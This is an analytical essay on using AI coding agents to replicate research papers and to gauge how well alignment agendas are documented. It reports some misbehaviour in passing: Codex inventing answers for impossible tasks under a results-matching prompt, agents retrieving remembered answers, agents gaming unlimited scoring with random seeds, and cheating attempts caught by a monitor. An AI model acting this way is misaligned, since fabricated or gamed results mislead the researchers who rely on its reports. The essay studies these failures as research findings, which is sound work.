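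In SocSci-Repro-Bench, Codex failed to produce any answer for 17.8% of the tasks when it did not have the paper, often because of missing software or file paths that worked only on the authors' computers. With the paper, this fell to 12.2%. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that Codex may have used the paper to work out how the files were organised or in what order to run them. Claude Code repaired the same packages without the paper and never failed to produce an answer, so it did not need the paper to get the code running.

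The gain therefore measures a gap for a particular agent, much as PaperRepro defines tacit knowledge relative to an agent. That gap is the relevant one for someone planning to revive an agenda next year with the best agent available. The gain is less useful for tracking whether a field's authors are documenting their work better, because the measured gap would shrink with each new model.

One remedy is to have the same panel of agents try to replicate every new set of papers. The panel should include some weaker models, which may be more informative because they fill in fewer of the details a paper leaves out. Open-weight models are best for this because anyone can store a copy, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model.

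Another approach is to have an agent list the gaps directly, as in ReproRepo. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare the text of 100 randomly chosen papers with each paper's code. It found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Many were mismatches between what the paper describes and what the code does. Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial.

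An omission stays on such a list even if a later model could guess the answer. But the method needs released code, which 13 of the 100 papers did not have.

### What the agent remembers

Contamination can distort the gain from the notes as well as the score. An agent that remembers a paper's published number may succeed with or without the notes, which inflates both scores and obscures the difference between them. If the agent instead remembers a detail the paper omits, perhaps from the authors' code, the notes add nothing and the paper wrongly looks complete.

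Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to identify the anonymised papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench. Claude Code rarely could, and Codex mostly answered "unknown" and fully identified none. Codex still solved 62.1% of the tasks, so agents can evidently rerun code well without recognising its source.

A second test used CORE-Bench, which leaves titles and authors' names visible. Both agents solved every task from its 28 social science papers. When the team removed the identifying information, Claude Code's success rate fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents had been retrieving answers instead of only reproducing the analyses.

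The agents may have scored lower on the anonymised packages partly because they could no longer identify the paper. However, Codex also went from always producing an answer to producing none for 16.7% of the tasks. Removing names from folders and scripts can break code, and removing documentation can take useful instructions with it. Someone could test these explanations by adding a file with only the title and authors to each anonymised package. If the scores recovered, the agents must have been using the paper's identity.

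Recognition tests are less useful for reimplementation, because the agent has to read the paper, and the text identifies it. An agent may also have absorbed a paper's method without being able to name the paper. Comparing an agent's results on papers from before and after its model's training data ends avoids both problems. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, results were similar for the two groups, even when Alizadeh and colleagues dated papers by their preprints, which often appear long before the published version.

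Krsteski and Meyer suggest a way to find suspicious tasks when nobody has notes to add. They predict how hard a task should be from its description and other features, then compare the prediction with how agents did. They predicted nearly average difficulty for two tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents solved the first only 9% of the time, and an OpenAI audit had found that its instructions lacked necessary information. Agents solved the second 72% of the time, and the same audit had discussed it as an example of contamination.

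These two examples were selected, and overall the predictions had only a moderate rank correlation (0.40) with the measured difficulties. The method could help researchers decide which papers to inspect first, but it could not show that a particular paper has a gap.

### Effort and instructions

An agent's ability also depends on how hard it tries, which a few sentences of instructions can change. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Codex on SocSci-Repro-Bench under four conditions.

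| What Codex had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Code and data, with the same instructions as Claude Code | 47.2% |
| Code and data, with extra advice on repairing software problems | 62.1% |
| The same, plus the paper | 65.4% |
| Code, data and the paper, with a prompt to look for analyses that match the published results | 74.1% |

Giving Codex the paper raised its success rate by about 3 points, while the two changes in instructions raised it by 15 and 9. With the last prompt, Codex also left almost no tasks unanswered, but it was less honest about the ten impossible ones. It recognised 90% of them when it had the paper with ordinary instructions, and 60% with this prompt. In the other cases it made up an answer, often using numbers from the paper.

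An experimenter who added notes and changed the instructions at the same time would probably credit the notes with some of the instructions' effect. Notes might also make an agent more persistent simply by suggesting that the result is achievable. Raff suspected that authors' replies had encouraged him in the same way.

### Conflicting results from one conference

The largest collection of replication attempts by agents comes from the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organised this event with the research website alphaXiv in July and August 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to produce 6,816 public logbooks of their attempts on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced.

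Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for participating agents, tells them to use the authors' code if it exists and otherwise to attempt an independent reproduction. The totals therefore combine reruns with reimplementations, and they also depend on how many people tried each paper. Papers averaged about three logbooks each, and a popular paper could look better documented than an obscure one just because more people attempted it.

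Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11% of the total. The rate among papers with more than one logbook must have been higher, because a paper with only one could not produce a conflict.

Two attempts to replicate a claim can conflict even when the paper is clear. In a reply to a post by ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, a commenter compared two attempts at the same mathematical claim. ProCreations tested the very end of the claim's range, found that the claim failed there and recorded it as false. Another participant tested points inside the range, explained away a near miss close to the end and recorded the claim as verified. The judge accepted both because each logbook contained evidence for its own conclusion, so the commenter wrote that the verdict "describes the logbook, not the paper". The paper had stated the range clearly enough, but ProCreations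 had tested it more thoroughly.

Some attempts barely involved the paper. One paper proposes a way for language models to process very long texts with much less memory. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, instead had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answer ten unrelated mathematics problems twice each, and it got 30% right. JIghomena presents this as small-scale support for two of the paper's six claims, including one about memory use, which the experiment did not measure, and marks the other four as inconclusive. Another logbook, also titled *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, substitutes five mathematics problems for a different paper's experiments.

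Under the rules of Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), a claim earned two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification and one for a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale. Participants were supposed to use a toy version only when the real experiment was not feasible. For many it probably was not, because Hugging Face offered only $20 of computing credit each to the first 750 applicants.

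The event's totals are therefore a poor measure of how well machine-learning papers are written. But a reader could use the conflicting logbooks to check, for each of the 242 papers, whether the teams disagreed because they filled in a missing detail differently, tested different parts of a claim or ran experiments of different sizes. Only the first of these reasons suggests that the paper is incomplete.

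### Knowledge that exists only in a model

Suppose an agent that has never seen a paper or its code correctly guesses a detail the paper omits. One could object that this detail is still not codified, because nobody can look it up, cite it or check it against a source. The model may also give a different answer next time, and its developer may withdraw the model.

The objection is correct under the definition of codified knowledge used here, because a model's weights do not count as papers, code or data, even though they are stored in a file. A study that counts the agent's guess as part of the paper will overstate how complete the paper is.

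But someone trying to revive a line of research mainly needs the right detail, and a model that reliably supplies it is as useful as a document while the model is available. In the economists' terms, a language model is now a codebook that nearly every newcomer has. Much of the information it supplies also came from documents, even if the newcomer would never have found them.

The reply is strongest for fields with many published papers. A model can guess a standard setting in image classification because it has learned from thousands of papers that use one. It has much less to learn from when a dormant research agenda has only a dozen papers and its own terminology, so it will know the least about these agendas, which are the ones most in need of reviving.

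People who rely on a model to fill in what a paper leaves out can remove that dependence with little effort. After a successful replication, the agent can list every choice the paper left open and what it chose. Once someone has checked this list and stored it with the paper, the knowledge is codified.

### Controls for a sound study

A study that uses agents to measure how complete a set of papers is would need the following controls.

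1. **The same agent and papers with and without notes.** Each attempt should start in a fresh session. The authors should write the notes before seeing how the agents fail, and the notes should not contain the published results. A third group of runs should get notes of similar length that only repeat what the paper already contains. Any improvement in those runs comes from emphasis or encouragement, not from missing information.
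2. **Agents of several strengths.** At least one should succeed on roughly a third to two-thirds of the papers without notes, which leaves room for improvement. The exact model, scaffold version and budget should stay the same throughout. Bulut found that repeated submissions with the same model and scaffold labels differed by more than measurement error could explain.
3. **A common set of reference tasks.** These let researchers place new agents on the old scale when the original ones are no longer available. They need not be expensive. In Bulut's analysis, 25 well-chosen tasks ranked agents almost exactly as all 500 did (r = 0.98).
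4. **Papers newer than the models' training data.** For older papers, the agent should first try to guess the results without running anything. Web access should be off, or restricted to software and data.
5. **Targets that someone else has chosen in advance.** In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, an agent divided four papers into targets for itself. All twelve runs passed, with all 158 targets matched, but repeated runs divided the papers differently and varied in how close their numbers came. A perfect score under those conditions says little about the papers.
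6. **Fixed effort and repeated attempts.** Every agent should have the same time, computing budget and instructions in each condition. The main result should be the success rate per attempt, because the best of several attempts rewards guessing.
7. **Some impossible tasks.** Removing an essential data file from a few papers shows how often an agent invents an answer. The researchers can then judge how far to trust its other successes.
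8. **An expert with the notes.** If a specialist who has the notes and the same computing budget cannot obtain the result either, the target should not count against the paper's text or the agent.
9. **A random sample of papers.** The researchers should report how many they had to exclude and why.

Authors' time may be the scarcest resource, since even the invented example called for notes on about 80 papers from each agenda.

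## Applying the test to alignment research agendas

No published study appears to rank alignment agendas by how often AI agents can replicate their papers. The closest evidence comes from general benchmarks that include a few alignment papers, and from experiments in which agents did new alignment research. The experiments are more useful, because a funder deciding whether an agenda can safely go dormant needs to know whether a newcomer could continue it.

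### Alignment papers in existing benchmarks

Only one of PaperBench's 20 papers is clearly about alignment. It examines how preference training, in which a language model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, makes the model's output less toxic. Among the 100 papers in *RECLAIM*, the clearest case is a study by Hang Chen and colleagues of "circuits", the sets of internal parts a language model uses for particular tasks. Chen and colleagues released no code, and the target experiment needs an estimated 24 hours on an H100 processor. As mentioned earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran an easier method on this paper than the assigned one.

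Two more of the 100 papers are probably about alignment, judging by their targets. One target is a "safety rate" above 90%, and the other is a win rate of 66.1%, a common measure in preference training.

Four agents tried each paper once, so these three papers provide at most 12 attempts. At the benchmark's overall success rate of 18%, about two of the 12 would succeed, which is far too few to compare one agenda with another. We would learn little more from a score on PaperBench's one alignment paper, since scores there vary so much between attempts by the same agent.

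The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions offer a much larger pool. According to Abid, the organisers extracted 35,908 claims from the papers that participants examined, and a conference of that size includes many alignment papers. If someone sorted those papers by agenda, the success rates would still mix reruns with reimplementations, but the logbooks would show which agendas make claims that an agent can test.

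### Four kinds of agenda

Replication needs a result to match, and some agendas have many more of these than others.

| What the agenda mainly produces | Example | What a replicator could match |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with an automatic score | Weak-to-strong supervision | A number |
| Experiments that someone has to interpret | Interpretability | Some numbers and an explanation |
| Theorems | The learning-theoretic agenda | A proof that a computer can check |
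| Arguments and problem framings | Embedded agency | Nothing |

Weak-to-strong supervision is the study of how a weak model can train a stronger one. It is a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

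gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 75% of the gap. An agent that reimplements a published method can compare its result with the published figure, so nobody has to judge whether it succeeded.

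Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. They report numbers, such as how much accuracy falls when they disable one part, but their conclusion is usually an explanation in words. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that redid six published circuit analyses. The agent's explanations seemed to agree with the human researchers', but a closer look revealed problems with the evaluation. Explanations can vary a lot between runs, and often nobody knows the correct one. The agent may also have remembered some of the answers, because the analyses come from papers published between 2022 and 2024.

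Checking the code as well as the explanation helps. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates interpretability research by examining the code and data alongside the paper. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Human reviewers are therefore an imperfect standard too, at least when they rely mostly on reading.

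Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of AI systems that learn, and to prove that some of them are aligned. *Research Agendas*, a list of posts on the forum LessWrong, includes her original 2018 statement of the agenda and a 2023 status report. An agent could replicate one of the theorems by translating its published proof into a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step.

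A strong agent may find its own proof where the printed one has a gap, so a checked proof shows that the theorem is true but not that the paper explained it adequately. The steps the agent had to add would be better evidence of what the paper lacks. A computer also cannot check whether the definitions capture what Kosoy means by an aligned system, which a successor would need to understand before deciding which theorem to prove next.

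Embedded agency began as a series of posts in 2018, starting with *Embedded Agents*. The series argues that standard theories of rational choice treat an agent as separate from its environment, but a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. It groups the resulting problems under four headings: decision theory, world-models, delegation, and conflict between an agent's own parts. The posts contain no experiment to repeat, and an AI agent might summarise them perfectly and still be unable to tell whether a new idea would help with any of these problems.

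Most agendas mix more and less codified work. Interpretability researchers have some automatically scored tasks, for example, and people who work on embedded agency sometimes prove theorems.

### What a ranking by replication would favour

Weak-to-strong supervision would probably rank first even if all four agendas were equally well documented. Its results are scored automatically, so an agent can make up for a vague paper by changing its code until its score matches the published one. An agent that has written a mistaken explanation of a circuit may get no sign of the mistake, so it can't make up for a vague paper in the same way.

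The ranking would be partly right, though, because people who compete on a shared score usually have to publish their data and scoring code, which makes more of their knowledge available to outsiders.

Embedded agency would either be missing from the ranking or come last with a score of zero. Either way, the ranking would not show whether the posts explain the agenda well. This would be common, since Wen and colleagues point out that most current alignment research has no automatic measure of success.

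Problem framings need a different test. Researchers on the agenda could describe 50 imaginary results and privately mark which ones would count as progress. An agent would then read the published documents and predict their answers. If it agreed with the researchers about as often as they agreed with one another, that would be evidence that the documents convey their standard of progress. The researchers would have to write new examples for each test. They might also find that they disagree among themselves, which would be useful to know.

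### Repeating results and continuing the work

An agent might be able to replicate every paper in an agenda but not write the next one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked it to write its own paper. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

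They did this for two papers. One, written partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling AI models, and GPUs for its experiments.

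The agents completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses were similar to the authors'. But the authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex went wrong in much the same ways.

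Lack of access to the field's standards doesn't seem to explain this. The agents had already read many of the same objections from AI reviewers before the authors graded the papers. They responded by adding caveats rather than designing better experiments, apparently because they lacked the skill to act on the criticism. The critics of the economists' scheme had in mind this difference between knowing facts and having a skill.

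Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Even so, the agents failed at the judgement that replication rarely requires, so a high replication rate could make an agenda look easier to resume than it is.

### Automated alignment researchers

Agents have done much better at new research on a problem with an automatic score. In the weak-to-strong study, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing code and findings, recovered 97% within five days. The agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

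This comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the two people only adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. Some agents abused the unlimited scoring by trying many random starting values and keeping the one that scored best. Still, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, so its success was not just luck. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' better ideas on a production model, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

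The agents had made progress on an existing line of research using its literature, working code for older methods and a score. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to revive a dormant agenda with similar resources. But two of the people who set up the problem, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had also co-written the 2023 paper that introduced weak-to-strong supervision in this form. They and their colleagues chose the models and data and removed shortcuts they could foresee. A newcomer would have had to do this without them, and Wen and colleagues expect this kind of work to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

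The agents recovered more of the gap when the researchers assigned each one a different direction. When they chose for themselves, they soon converged on a few approaches. The variety probably helped more than the researchers' judgement did, because agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the researchers had a tacit sense of which directions were promising. The directions were also written into the agents' instructions, so they were no longer tacit.

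A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), gave agents ten problems that public benchmarks already measured, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Teams of five agents read the literature, proposed ways of training a small model, and tested them for up to 48 hours. On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

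Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. They might well have caught up if they had been able to keep trying.

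A second experiment in the same study bears more directly on tacit knowledge. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in another 30. Both sets did about equally well. If experienced researchers had important knowledge about where to look that was missing from the literature, the runs that started from their ideas should have done better. But a written idea may not convey everything its author knows, and the agents could not ask the researchers questions.

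The agents' methods fit this interpretation. In a shorter account of the work, Anthropic reports that 98% of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy used a single published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents succeeded mainly by refining published techniques. For problems like these, choosing a method does not seem to require much tacit knowledge.

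The same approach may also work on larger models. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. But the released model was also trained for many purposes that the benchmarks do not measure, so these figures do not show that Sonnet nearly replaced that training.

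The agents in the follow-up also had to document their work better than most people do. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper about its method, including the training settings and how it built its data. A monitoring model compared this paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper omitted an important detail needed to reproduce it. The monitor probably missed some omissions, but human authors could use the same check before they stop working on an agenda.

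### Choosing experiments

Deciding which experiments to run is a skill that falls between carrying out a given method and choosing a research problem. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark released in October, measures this skill on eight AI research tasks. One model designs the experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent implements them, so a model gets no advantage from being a better programmer. Twenty-four human researchers worked on the tasks with the same budgets as the models.

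With 40 hours of GPU time, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the human baseline. Across the 20 models tested, how efficiently models use computing time for experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The agents in the shadow evaluations used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so newer models may already make fewer of the same mistakes.

However, the tasks in *TasteVal* are much easier to judge than most alignment research. Each has an easily verified result and runs on a single H100 processor. The models improved mainly through modest optimisation rather than novel ideas. An agent that is good at finding the next useful experiment under these conditions might still abandon a promising hypothesis too early when it has no score to measure its progress.

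If models can choose experiments well, this skill doesn't require years in a laboratory with people who already have it. But it may still not be written down anywhere, because a model can also acquire it by attempting many research tasks during training and learning from the results, much as Polanyi's pupil learns what the teacher cannot say. A newcomer with access to such a model could use the skill even if the agenda's own documents contained none of it.

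People chose the research problem in every one of these studies. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision, Chen and colleagues chose the ten alignment failures, and the two unpublished papers supplied their own questions. *TasteVal* does not measure the choice of problem either. These studies therefore leave open whether that choice depends on tacit knowledge. The question matters most for agendas like embedded agency, where much of the work is deciding what the problem is.

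### A study of three agendas

A first study could compare weak-to-strong supervision, circuit analysis and the learning-theoretic agenda. Someone outside the study would draw a random sample of papers and posts from each agenda and record what share of them contain a result that someone could try to replicate. The study should report this share next to any replication rate, because a rate of 80% means much less if it covers only a tenth of an agenda's output.

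The study would need about 30 results from each agenda. The learning-theoretic agenda may have too few papers for this, so the study might have to use several theorems from the same paper, which would make the estimate for that agenda less certain.

| Agenda | What the agent must produce | What the authors' notes would supply | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | The published share of the gap recovered, within a set tolerance | Unstated settings and data preparation | Rerun the code and compare the numbers |
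| Circuit analysis | A chosen measurement and an explanation of the circuit | How the authors selected components and interpreted them | Rerun the code; two specialists grade the explanation |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A formal version of the printed proof | Steps and conventions that the proof leaves out | Use a proof checker, with a formal statement that the author has approved |

Each agent would attempt every result under the three conditions from the previous section: with the documents alone, with the authors' notes added, and with added notes that contain nothing new. With three attempts per condition by both an open-weight model and a stronger one, the 90 results would require 90 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,620 attempts.

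For each agenda, an agent would make 90 attempts under each condition. The earlier invented example needed about 80 papers per agenda to detect a 30-point difference in the gain from notes. Three attempts at one paper give less information than one attempt at each of three papers, so a study of this size could probably detect only differences larger than 30 points. Doubling the number of papers would help more than doubling the number of attempts.

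This would not be very expensive. The runs in *RECLAIM* cost $12.21 on average, so 1,620 attempts would cost about $20,000, although a leading commercial model could cost several times as much per run. If authors spent four hours on each set of notes and received $150 an hour, the rate paid to human researchers in the follow-up study, the notes would cost another $54,000. A funder could hire fewer authors at first and begin with the agenda most likely to lose its researchers.

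Contamination would be hard to avoid, since dormant agendas are old and their documents have been public for years. Asking the agents to guess each numerical result before running anything would reveal only part of what they remember. Researchers would also need to watch for cheating. A monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of the roughly 1,600 transcripts Anthropic checked from the follow-up study, so a study of similar size would probably have some too.

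A second stage would test whether newcomers can choose what to work on. For each agenda, the organisers would collect ten project proposals from its own researchers, ten from human newcomers who had read only the documents, and ten from agents given the same documents. They would rewrite all the proposals in one format, and other researchers from the agenda would rank them without knowing who wrote which. The follow-up study collected 30 ideas from its 28 researchers, so this number is realistic for a large agenda, but a small one might not have enough people to write and rank the proposals.

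If the newcomers' proposals ranked as high as the insiders', the documents would apparently convey what the agenda's researchers consider worth doing. If they ranked lower, the organisers could interview the insiders, give the transcripts to a new group of newcomers and agents, and repeat the test. Any improvement would show that the interviews contained something the documents lacked. If the interviews made no difference, the funder would have a reason to keep at least one experienced researcher on the agenda.

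The rankings would measure agreement with the insiders, who may be wrong about what will work. Wen and colleagues did not expect several of their agents' successful directions to work. The organisers could partly check for this by carrying out a few proposals from each group, including some the insiders ranked low. This would be fairly quick for weak-to-strong supervision, where a training run takes less than two hours, but for the learning-theoretic agenda it might take years to find out whether a proposal was any good.
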